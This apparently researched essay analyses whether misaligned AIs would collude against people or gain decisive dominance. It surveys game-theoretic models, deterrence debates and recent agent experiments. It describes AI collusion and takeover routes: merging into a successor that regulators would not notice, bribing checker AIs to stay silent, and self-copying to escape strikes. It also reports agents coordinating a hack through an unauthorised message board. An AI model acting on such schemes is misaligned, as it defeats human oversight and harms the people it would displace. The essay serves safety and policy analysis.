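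Other writers reach the same conclusion without any unusual reasoning about code. Colonial powers with a long history of war have still combined to exploit the people they colonised, and rival oligarchs have done the same to their own countries. On this account, the powerful need no loyalty to one another because they can exchange offers faster and more precisely than the weak can, adjusting a deal many times to suit themselves before the weak get a say. For example, a tribal leader might try to sell his knowledge of the land to two hostile industrial nations. Their envoys share a history he knows nothing about and talk to each other far more often than to him, so they see through his scheme and may settle the matter between themselves.

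### Is collusion fragile?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, replied that AIs collude only under certain conditions, most of which designers can avoid. Collusion is easy for a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can succeed despite some defectors. It is hard for many systems with different training and objectives, especially if they communicate through narrow channels, keep no memory of earlier tasks and fail if any one of them reveals the plan. Designers have ordinary reasons to prefer such variety. They get better answers by having several systems propose solutions and others look for mistakes, and each system can work with only the information its task requires.

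Suppose a plot fails if any one of twenty checkers reports it, and each checker has a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the plot stays hidden about 12 percent of the time. If they are copies of one model and all decide alike, it stays hidden 90 percent of the time.

An open uprising doesn't need every AI to join, though. In the opening example, thirteen of the twenty AIs are enough, and if each has an independent 90 percent chance of joining, at least thirteen will join more than 99.9 percent of the time. Variety among AIs therefore protects people well against secret plots but poorly against AIs strong enough to act in the open.

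Drexler argues only that some arrangements of question-answering AIs would resist collusion, which leaves open how AIs would behave if they operated freely on the internet. He would use these arrangements to plan and build physical defences in advance, so that dangerous AIs' later plans would have little effect. Yudkowsky accepts that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asks what people could do with them that would stop stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. Much of their disagreement is about whether weaker systems can do enough in time. Drexler's conditions may also be hard to maintain, since the largest models learn from much the same text and their developers connect them to the internet to make money.

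### Why an AI might prefer people as partners

Some of Yudkowsky's critics say AIs with different goals are rivals for the same universe, so they have no more reason to ally with one another than with people. His defenders answer that two AIs would each rather have an even chance of getting the universe than be switched off, so they would gain by acting together. But an AI could also gain by siding with people, so it would have to compare the two offers.

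In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, suppose people have power 3 and two AIs have power 4 and 5. Any two of the three can throw out the third and divide the prize in proportion to their power. The weaker AI would get 4/7 of the prize, or 57 percent, by siding with people, but 4/9, or 44 percent, by siding with the stronger AI. People would also do better with the weaker AI, getting 43 percent instead of the 38 percent they would get with the stronger one.

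What happens then depends on who can make binding promises.

| Who can make binding promises | Who ends up ruling | People's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | people and both AIs | 25% |
| The AIs, but only to each other | the two AIs | 0% |
| Everyone | people and the weaker AI | 43% |

When nobody can make binding promises, people survive because the weaker AI knows the stronger one would turn on it next. If the AIs could trust each other, they would lose that reason to keep people in the group. Yudkowsky expects the worst case for people, in which AIs can verify one another's promises and people can't take part.

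His defenders add that anyone who understood AIs well enough to join their agreements could build an AI that shared human goals, and wouldn't need to play AIs off against one another. But people might need to verify much less than an AI's whole mind. For example, if an AI promised to hand over half its computers, anyone could check whether it had.

Some AIs may partly share human goals. If they could recognise one another, they might form the core of a coalition friendly to people, while misaligned AIs might form a rival one. Writers who expect this compare it to the democracies' alliance in the Second World War. The comparison is shaky because the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy and had earlier divided Poland with Germany, did most of the fighting against Germany on land.

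Colonial history supports both sides of the dispute. European powers fought one another for territory and took local allies. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, made peace with both France and Britain in 1701, and for about half a century both empires sought their support with gifts and trade. Once Britain had driven France out of Canada, the British commander cut the gifts. In 1884 and 1885 European governments that distrusted one another met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African ruler present. Ethiopia kept its independence by defeating Italy in 1896, partly with weapons from other European countries. Rivalry between colonial powers helped local peoples until one power won or the rivals came to terms. Colonisers also needed local guides, soldiers and traders, while AIs might not need such help.

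### Promises that bind and goals that merge

Game theorists have described how agents that read each other's code could cooperate without courts to enforce their agreements. In Salib and Goldstein's example, two sides attack each other although both would prefer peace. Suppose each side lets a program decide for it, and each program can read the other. Both sides can choose a program that keeps the peace if the other program is an exact copy of it and attacks otherwise. Neither side then gains by switching programs, because the other side's program would attack, leaving the side that switched worse off than in peace.

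The method works only if the program an AI shows is the one it will run. Current AIs consist of enormous arrays of numbers that nobody can interpret reliably, and an AI could show one set of numbers while running another. To use the method, two AIs would need a much better understanding of each other's workings, or hardware that both trusted.

AIs might instead merge by building a successor whose goals combined theirs, then giving it all their weapons and computers. This would solve the commitment problem, since neither original AI could break the deal afterwards. Suppose the AIs of power 4 and 5 would destroy a fifth of all resources by fighting. Under the contest formula with m = 2, the weaker AI can expect 31 percent of the original total from a war and the stronger one 49 percent. A successor that devoted 39 percent of resources to the weaker AI's goals and 61 percent to the stronger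 one's would leave both better off, but they would have to write those shares into its goals. If one AI wanted paperclips and the other staples, a successor that only maximized the combined number might make nothing but staples because they took slightly fewer resources to make.

A merged coalition can be dominant even if none of its members was close to dominance. In the example of twenty AIs that each hold 4 percent of all power, their merged successor would hold 80 percent and, under the same formula, have a 94 percent chance of beating people. Regulators who watched only for one AI growing too strong would see no warning before the merger. Unlike a group of conspirators, the successor would not have to worry about partners betraying it.

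The bargaining beforehand might still take a long time. In the model in *Does the grand coalition form?*, patient players are guaranteed to reach an agreement covering everyone only in certain cases, such as when there are three players or when they have little to gain by holding out for a better division. Agreement is hardest to guarantee among automated negotiators that exchange offers every few seconds, because they lose almost nothing by holding out for another round.

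In that model, a bloc that leaves someone out never lasts forever, because bringing in the outsiders always creates a gain to share. But newcomers share only the gain that their joining creates. If the AIs merged first and people joined later, people could expect little more than the merged AI would have left them anyway. The model also assumes that everyone can sign a binding agreement.

### One AI or many

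In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether people would be safer with one superintelligence or several. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will almost certainly be on humanity's side. They weigh this against the danger of a long war between AIs that kills people as bystanders, and tentatively conclude that several AIs would be safer.

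The thought experiment doesn't specify what a tenth of the AIs could achieve. With twenty equal AIs, two on average would side with people. If the other eighteen united, those two would have about a 1 percent chance of beating them under the contest formula with m = 2, which is worse than the 10 percent chance people would have with a single AI. If the eighteen split into two hostile blocs of nine, each bloc would need the two for a majority, which would give them a great deal of influence. So the case for several AIs depends heavily on whether the misaligned ones unite.

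It also depends on each AI turning out well or badly independently of the others. If developers trained all twenty with the same flawed method, they might all have the same flaw. The chance of all twenty turning out badly would then be about the same as for a single AI.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model whether more than one AI would survive. Let A be the time the first AI needs to prepare an attack, D the time a second AI needs to prepare a defence, and L the second AI's lag behind the first. The first AI ends up alone if

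A < L + D

Suppose that on average the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. With the modest uncertainty the paper assumes around these averages, the second AI survives about 99.7 percent of the time. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, it almost never survives. The paper provisionally considers it likely that an attack would take less time than either the lag or a defence, so the outcome it considers safer may be the less likely. The basic model leaves out alliances. A second AI that could borrow defences from people or other AIs could prepare a defence sooner, which is one reason for it to want allies early.

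### How AI agents choose partners today

Researchers have begun to study this with language models, the AIs behind today's chatbots and software agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a real incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face for several days. AI agents can therefore already join forces without being told to.

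Most of those agents were copies of one another. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out that several motives could explain the agents' cooperation. They may have cared about the group, expected copies to share their goals, or found it easy to guess what a copy would do. An agent that cares about its group should keep cooperating when its interests and the group's diverge, while one that cooperates only because of shared goals should stop.

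To separate such motives, Perrault and Wilder placed three models in a simulated economy. Each agent earned credits for work, paid 10 credits a round for upkeep, and shut down for good if its balance fell below zero. Each agent chose among packages that split work and pay between itself and another AI.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued another AI's credits as highly as its own if the prompt called that AI its "continuation", a "fork" of it, or an AI with similar goals. It usually let itself shut down so that its continuation could have 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork, even though the prompt otherwise described the two identically. It shared more credits when its choices were public. It became much less generous, even to copies, when the prompt described a training exercise that scored each model on its own credits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 treated nearly all AIs as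 well as itself, but was more willing to let an AI shut down if that AI had spent its spare credits on video games. It also began to favour copies of itself under the scoring rule. Perrault and Wilder stress that small changes in framing can change these results dramatically.

Labels alone can also divide AI agents. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families elect a leader or vote members out. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. All the agents had the same objective, and none gained by favouring its own family. The researchers measured how closely the subgroups that formed matched the families, from about 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. The match was 0.02 to 0.08 without family labels and 0.24 to 0.76 with them. When the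 researchers shuffled the labels, the agents grouped by the false ones. On average, labelled groups succeeded 81 percent of the time, against 96 percent for unlabelled groups.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time when the participants had no group, 16.7 percent when they belonged to the model's own group and 7.6 percent when they belonged to another. When the groups were AIs and humans, the models followed AIs 17.4 percent of the time and humans 11.8 percent. The rate for humans was not clearly different from the rate for participants with no group, so the models favoured AIs but did not clearly penalise humans. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step first, most of these differences became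 small enough to be explained by chance.

In a simulation in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), agents also favoured their own group. They suppressed this bias when dealing with humans, but it returned when they doubted that the other party was human. An attacker could plant that doubt.

Few experiments test whether AI coalitions last. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) had six agents built on 2024 models sort themselves into teams to answer questions. Teams counted as stable if no agent wanted to switch. This happened in 42 percent of episodes with ordinary prompts, 58 percent when the agents reasoned step by step, and 73 percent when the prompt led them through the costs and benefits of each team. Random assignment produced stable teams in 28 percent of episodes. The main obstacle was that agents sometimes gave different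 answers when asked the same question again. Newer models are probably more consistent, which would make their teams more stable.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents tended to cooperate when they played several rounds and both could gain. One of the games was Cournot competition, in which rival firms decide how much to produce. The firms cooperate by limiting output to keep prices high, at buyers' expense.

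None of these agents had much at stake or any lasting goal of its own, whereas the dispute is about AIs whose goals conflict enough to fight over. The label experiments suggest that current AIs side with whatever they take to be their own kind, and that people could weaken an AI bloc by hiding or changing labels. A much stronger AI would probably care less about labels and more about what it stood to gain, especially if the effect of reasoning in Soffer and colleagues' experiment carries over. Perrault and Wilder expect developers to train future agents to have steadier attitudes towards other AIs, so such experiments should come to predict later behaviour better.

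### What would settle the dispute

The table of binding promises suggests a direct test in which researchers give a human team power 3 and two AI agents power 4 and 5, then vary who can check whose promises. If the weaker AI often sided with the human team when promises bound everyone, people would have good reason to develop checkable deals with AIs. If it sided with the other AI even when that left it with a smaller share, it would prefer its own kind, and better terms might not change that.

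Drexler's claim needs a different kind of test. A developer could train some of its AIs to hide faults in their work, set a varied group of other AIs to check it, and let the first group offer the checkers rewards for staying silent. The developer would measure how often checkers reported the offers and how quickly that rate fell as the AIs became more capable or more alike. The AIs would have to believe that the offers were real, which is hard to arrange. In Perrault and Wilder's study, 19 percent of ordinary responses from the Chinese model GLM-5.3 included a remark that it might be in a test or simulation.

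Researchers could also measure whether AIs are learning to predict one another faster than people are learning to predict them. If one AI can tell from another's code whether it will keep a promise, and human experts with the best available tools can't, the AIs have the advantage that Yudkowsky describes. Researchers could run this test on current models and repeat it with each new generation to see whether the gap is growing. But tests on models that people can still control may not show what AIs would do once they were strong enough to do without people.

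## Could one AI come to outweigh everyone else combined, and stay there?

An AI with more than half of all power could do without allies. Whether one could reach that point depends on how fast it grows, how fast others copy its abilities, and whether they stop it first. Most detailed work on this question is about countries and companies, because they own the factories and data centres an AI would need.

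### How one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the transition to very advanced AI, asks in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage by economic growth alone.

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same factor. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all the work people do. A country could then use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output and so more workers. He represents this with the formula

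Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the time since then, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The formula makes an economy's growth rate equal to k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth by very much.

Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, and the United States produces 25 of the world's 100 units and starts out growing 3 percent a year. If every other country were smaller and kept to itself, the United States would pull away from them all. But countries that trade freely with one another grow as a single economy. If the rest of the world does this without the United States, its 75 units start out growing 9 percent a year. After ten years the United States has about 36 units and the others have 750, so the American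 share has fallen from 25 percent to less than 5.

The leader therefore needs more than half of world output to win this race. Once it has that much, it can refuse to trade and still outgrow the others. Davidson doubts that it could reach half through trade, because the others know its share would shrink towards zero without them, so they have no reason to offer it generous terms.

Even then, a small majority grows slowly. In Davidson's formula, 1 divided by a side's output falls at the same steady rate k for both sides, so the difference between the two values never changes. We can use that difference to calculate how much the world economy must grow before the leader has 90 percent of it.

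| Leader's starting share | Growth in world output before the leader has 90 percent |
|---|---|
| 51% | 111-fold |
| 55% | 22-fold |
| 60% | 11-fold |
| 72% | 4-fold |

The last row is close to Davidson's estimate for the United States. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from about 1 to 8 percent. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its ratio to the rest of the world would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or about 72 percent of the total. The same rise would give China two thirds. The comparison is generous, because Britain started from a very small share, took four centuries and never came near half. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about half of world output, so an alliance of them would not need such a rise.

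### Trade, copying and precedent

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson replies that a leader could still stop trading and keep its lead. If it had 60 percent of world output and a trade war cut everyone's output by two-thirds, it would still have 60 percent. It could threaten to stop trading to get a deal that preserved its lead, or separate its economy gradually. If output doubled every year or faster, the leader would soon make up the loss.

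This reply assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. If the leader's output fell by two-thirds, from 60 units to 20, and everyone else's fell by half, from 40 to 20, the leader would lose its majority. The leader might well lose a larger share, because the others could go on trading among themselves.

Davidson takes copying more seriously. A country that is behind can copy discoveries that the leader had to make from scratch, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph of how the model's performance rose with computing time, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar models much easier to build. To stop such copying, a government would have to ban its own companies from making many profitable sales. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI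 companies would earn a great deal by helping, say, German factories build robots, but those robots would then be in Germany.

He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks an American-led alliance might make that effort against authoritarian countries by extending existing controls on chip exports. He thinks a small group that had seized control of a government might also make such an effort.

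The last objection is that excluding others sets a precedent. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, any 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to take the first step. Davidson answers that a group might take the risk anyway, as people who stage coups do, or might use AI to make binding promises. He finds it more convincing that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that within a single country the government could stop any part from breaking away.

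The objection is also weaker if people choose the size of the bloc carefully. By Acemoglu and colleagues' rule for self-enforcing coalitions, a bloc of 51 equals would break up but a bloc of 63 would hold, because no majority within it could count on staying together. Fear of precedent might therefore bring 12 more people into the bloc and still leave 37 out.

### From a country to one AI

Some of these obstacles would be smaller for a single AI. It has no competing companies that want to sell its inventions abroad, and no members who fear being excluded next, unless its own copies become rivals. But an AI starts as software on computers that belong to someone else, without the land, factories and army that a country has.

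Davidson's appendix on whether one company could outgrow the world is closer to the case of an AI. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before rivals caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of it. A company with $1 trillion and a nine-month lead would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that robots and factories would at first take about a year to double, which would bring the company to only $1.7 trillion. He later thought a faster rate more plausible, because by then the company would have much better AI to design them. He considers it possible but unlikely that one company would outgrow the world, partly because the government would have strong reasons to step in.

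Even a huge economy may not bring the power to defeat everyone else. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson replies that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable those weapons eventually, though he calls this speculative.

The leader would also have to keep its lead. Once it reached the limits of what technology can do, it would stop growing and the others could catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by claiming most of the solar system's resources while it was still ahead. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take nearly all of those resources or only about 60 percent, since the others would know what they stood to lose.

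### A rising bar and a short lead

Matthew Barnett, who expects misaligned AIs to compromise with people, argues that the power needed to take over the world rises as everyone else's technology improves. The inventor of the gun gains little if other people soon have guns. Similarly, he argues, a very intelligent AI could not take over a world full of other very intelligent AIs, many of which would have their own reasons to prevent it.

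Suppose an AI has power 100 and everyone else together has 20, so it is dominant by a wide margin. If eleven other developers then build AIs with a tenth of its power each, the others have 130 between them and it goes back to being a leading agent. Barnett's argument therefore requires enough rivals to get AIs with a substantial fraction of the strongest AI's power in time, and to use them against it, but no rival has to match it.

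Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks rivals may not have time to catch up. If AI makes technology advance 100 times as fast as it does now, a six-month lead is worth 50 years of ordinary progress. He thinks that over the past century, a lead of about 20 years in military technology could have let a small country defeat a much larger one. Spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed, so an invention would be obsolete by the time rivals copied it. Leaks would also become rarer once AIs held the secrets instead of people. He concludes that even a small country with a six-month lead could outgrow the rest of the world, provided no one attacked or blockaded it.

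Davidson replied that AIs would do the copying too. If AI speeds up invention 100-fold, it should speed up imitation at least as much, since an imitator starts with more clues. Kokotajlo answered that the imitators would have only the weaker AIs of six months earlier. Davidson came to agree that a gap like this could be enormous, perhaps equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast.

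Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagree about what happens next. Davidson expects the burst of progress in software to stall, after which other countries would get AI nearly as good as the leader's. If factories and robots then took years to multiply, the others would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects physical growth to be so fast that the leader would already have more than half of all useful machinery. He thinks it would also use its lead to hold rivals back, through sabotage or political manoeuvres that its AIs devised. Davidson thinks makers of scarce equipment could resist. ASML, for instance, could refuse a bad deal from the leader and wait a few months for the next developer, though this works only if there is one.

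### How close the developers are now

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI ability into a single index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 11 November 2026, the institute's newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2. That was 5 points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. But OpenAI soon released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had roughly tied the record by 17 November. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, also ranked these two models first and second that month.

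Leads among AI models used to last longer. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI, while the next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Leads are also small when people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found the top four companies within 25 points of one another in March 2026 on a rating scale borrowed from chess. A 25-point gap means that people prefer the leader's answer only about 53 percent of the time.

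Other groups are further behind. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

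These gaps look small, but Kokotajlo's argument depends on how much progress happens during them. The table assumes that the lag in months stays the same when progress speeds up.

| Who is behind, and by how long | Worth of the lead at 10 times today's pace | Worth of the lead at 100 times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI behind Anthropic in November 2026, about a week | 10 weeks | 2 years |
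| Open-weight models, four months | 3 years | 33 years |
| Chinese models, seven months | 6 years | 58 years |

Kokotajlo's standard for a decisive lead is about 20 years. By that standard, no current lead would be decisive if progress became 10 times as fast. If it became 100 times as fast, the United States would have a decisive lead over China, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would have one over the other. The dominant party would then most likely be the leading American developers acting together, or whichever of them had absorbed the rest.

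Test scores also leave out much of what matters for power. They cover only released models, and the leading developers keep stronger ones to themselves. They don't show who has the most computers and so could run the most copies of an AI at once.

### Rivals who act before the gap opens

Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence. They propose to turn this threat into a stable system of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and would bomb data centres only if those failed. The danger sign would be a project in which thousands of AIs did AI research without people, since this is the most likely way for one side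 to leap ahead.

Rivals might act before one side became dominant, because nobody could then hold it to a promise of restraint (the commitment problem). *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses this problem to argue against a US race to superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it early, hoping to keep the war limited. A state that raced could also lose control of its AI, or the few people running it could become too powerful for any democracy to restrain.

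Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back if p is above 1 in 9. Inspections would therefore not need to be perfect. But this result depends on winning alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 9, p would have to be above one half, and if it were worth more than 10, racing would be better however likely the other side was to hold back. Governments that expect to control their AI and dominate the world with it may well value winning that highly.

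Tan (2025) is more pessimistic about races that have already begun, arguing in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of catastrophe restrains a state only if its own restraint would make its rival stop too. Suppose any superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe worth −1,000 to every state, and building a safe one first is worth 100. A state that builds first has an expected payoff of −10, and one that lets its rival build first has an expected payoff of −100. Building first would still be better by 90 if the catastrophe were worth −10,000, because the state faces the same risk either way. Tan suggests reducing the reward for coming first, for example by having states agree in advance that the winner will share the gains.

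Critics doubt that sabotage would work as a deterrent. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that AI research becomes automated gradually, so a state could pass any limit without a clear moment of violation. Developers can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign spies know less. Sabotage might also only delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably reached only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A state that believed it could win permanent security would accept such delays, so its rivals would have to threaten much broader attacks. MIRI would rather set limits earlier, on making advanced chips or building very large data centres, which outsiders can see.

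Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give rivals months or years to respond, and that today's large data centres are hard to hide or protect. They also say that deterrence can work without exact limits. For example, American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no one has tested how destructive it would have to be. They think the danger comes from the race itself, and that deterrence makes the race less chaotic. These are fair points, but they do not show that the threats would succeed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence, warns that if developers learn to block covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes will remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

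Rivals may also act on a mistaken fear. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even if a first strike could never destroy a rival's nuclear forces, leaders who worry that it might succeed could be quick to attack in a crisis.

This gives a leader a reason to cooperate that disappears if it becomes dominant. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a state on its way to dominance could lower the risk of war by convincing others that it would not trample them. Its rivals would only need to trust it enough that attacking looked worse than waiting. A newsletter post by Forethought suggests how weaker countries could get more than reassurance. They could keep supplying chips to the United States in return for access to the best AI, and keep the means to destroy American data centres if they lost that access. They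 could also demand that any American superintelligence refuse to help subdue them. This would be binding only if the United States could not retrain or replace the AI, which would mean giving the AI much of its own power. The post compares checking such a promise to predicting who would win a civil war.

All these plans are aimed at governments, but they could also stop an AI pursuing its own goals. A strike on a data centre disables whatever is running there, regardless of who controls it. But it would do much less against an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere, and rivals watching a government's behaviour might see no sign that its AI had begun to act for itself.

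### Would a dominant AI stay one agent?

So far we have assumed that the AI that outgrows everyone else is a single agent. But it would have to run factories, laboratories and armies through many copies or helpers, and these might not all stay loyal.

The economist Joshua Gans argues that an AI seeking power would face the same control problem as its makers. To gather resources much better than before, it might have to create another AI that specialised in gathering them, and that AI could keep them for itself. An AI that wanted only paperclips, and knew no way to control the second AI, would do better not to build it. It would choose to stay weak even though nothing outside it prevented it from gaining power.

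The more an AI has to gain, the less this restrains it. Suppose a helper would multiply the AI's resources by g if loyal and take them all if not. An AI that values every unit of resources equally should build the helper if the chance of loyalty is above 1/g. An AI with 1 percent of the world's resources that could gain control of nearly all of them should accept a helper with little more than a 1 percent chance of staying loyal. An AI that already has 90 percent could increase its resources by only a ninth, so it should require a 90 percent chance. Gans's argument therefore gives a dominant AI much more reason for caution than a rising one, at least until the dominant AI can expand into space.

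The AI might also be better than people at solving the problem. It would have to pass on only its own goals, which it could inspect and copy, and it could test many versions before trusting one with anything important. But a rising AI with rivals close behind would have little time for such tests, and might build helpers it didn't trust for the same reasons people race to build AIs they don't fully control.

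An AI that holds just over half of all power through helpers depends on every one of them. Bostrom's conspirators face a related danger, because they must fear a smaller group of insiders as well as outside enemies. If an AI holds 55 percent of all power through eleven helpers with 5 percent each, it loses its dominance as soon as one of them changes sides. If each helper has an independent 99 percent chance of staying loyal, the chance that all eleven do is about 90 percent.

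The usual reply is that a dominant AI could fill these posts with exact copies of itself. If every copy just wants paperclips to exist, no copy gains by overthrowing another. This would remove the conflict that Gans and Bostrom describe, but only for goals that don't refer to the AI itself. Copies that each want to be the one making the paperclips, or to keep running, are rivals from the moment of copying. One model in Perrault and Wilder's study made a similar distinction, usually giving itself up for a continuation but almost never for a fork.

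Copies may also drift apart. One that spent years running mines would have different memories, and perhaps different aims, from one that spent years negotiating with people. The AI could prevent this by stopping its copies from learning or by repeatedly resetting them, but that would make them worse at their work. Distance would make drift harder to prevent, because an order sent to a copy 100 light years away would take a century to arrive, and a report on whether the copy had obeyed would take another. Copies that stayed identical would share the same weaknesses, so an enemy that found a way to mislead one could mislead them all.

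If a dominant AI split, each part might hold less than half of all power and have to worry about coalitions again. People would then matter as possible allies, as long as they still had some power to offer.

### Evidence that could decide it

The most useful indicator is whether the gaps between developers shrink as progress speeds up. If AI research became ten times as fast and Chinese models were still seven months behind, that lead would represent ten times as much progress as it does now, and Kokotajlo's argument would look much stronger. If the gap shrank to a few weeks, rivals' AIs would be copying advances as fast as the leader's AIs were inventing them, as Davidson first expected. Researchers could measure copying speed directly by giving an AI a rival's new product and timing how long it takes to build an equivalent, then repeating the test with an AI from six months earlier.

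The speed of physical growth matters just as much. A robot factory that took a year to build a copy of itself would leave the rest of the world time to respond, but if it took a month, Davidson's $1 trillion company would overtake everyone else combined in nine months. No factory can yet copy itself at either speed without people, so the first ones to come close will give evidence of how fast this growth could be.

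Developers could test whether a dominant AI would stay united by running copies of one model for months with separate memories, budgets and tasks, then asking some of them to hand their resources back to the original. If the copies gave up less the longer they had been apart, a dominant AI's size would weaken it. If they always handed everything back, even when keeping it would have served their own tasks better, people could not count on a dominant AI breaking up.
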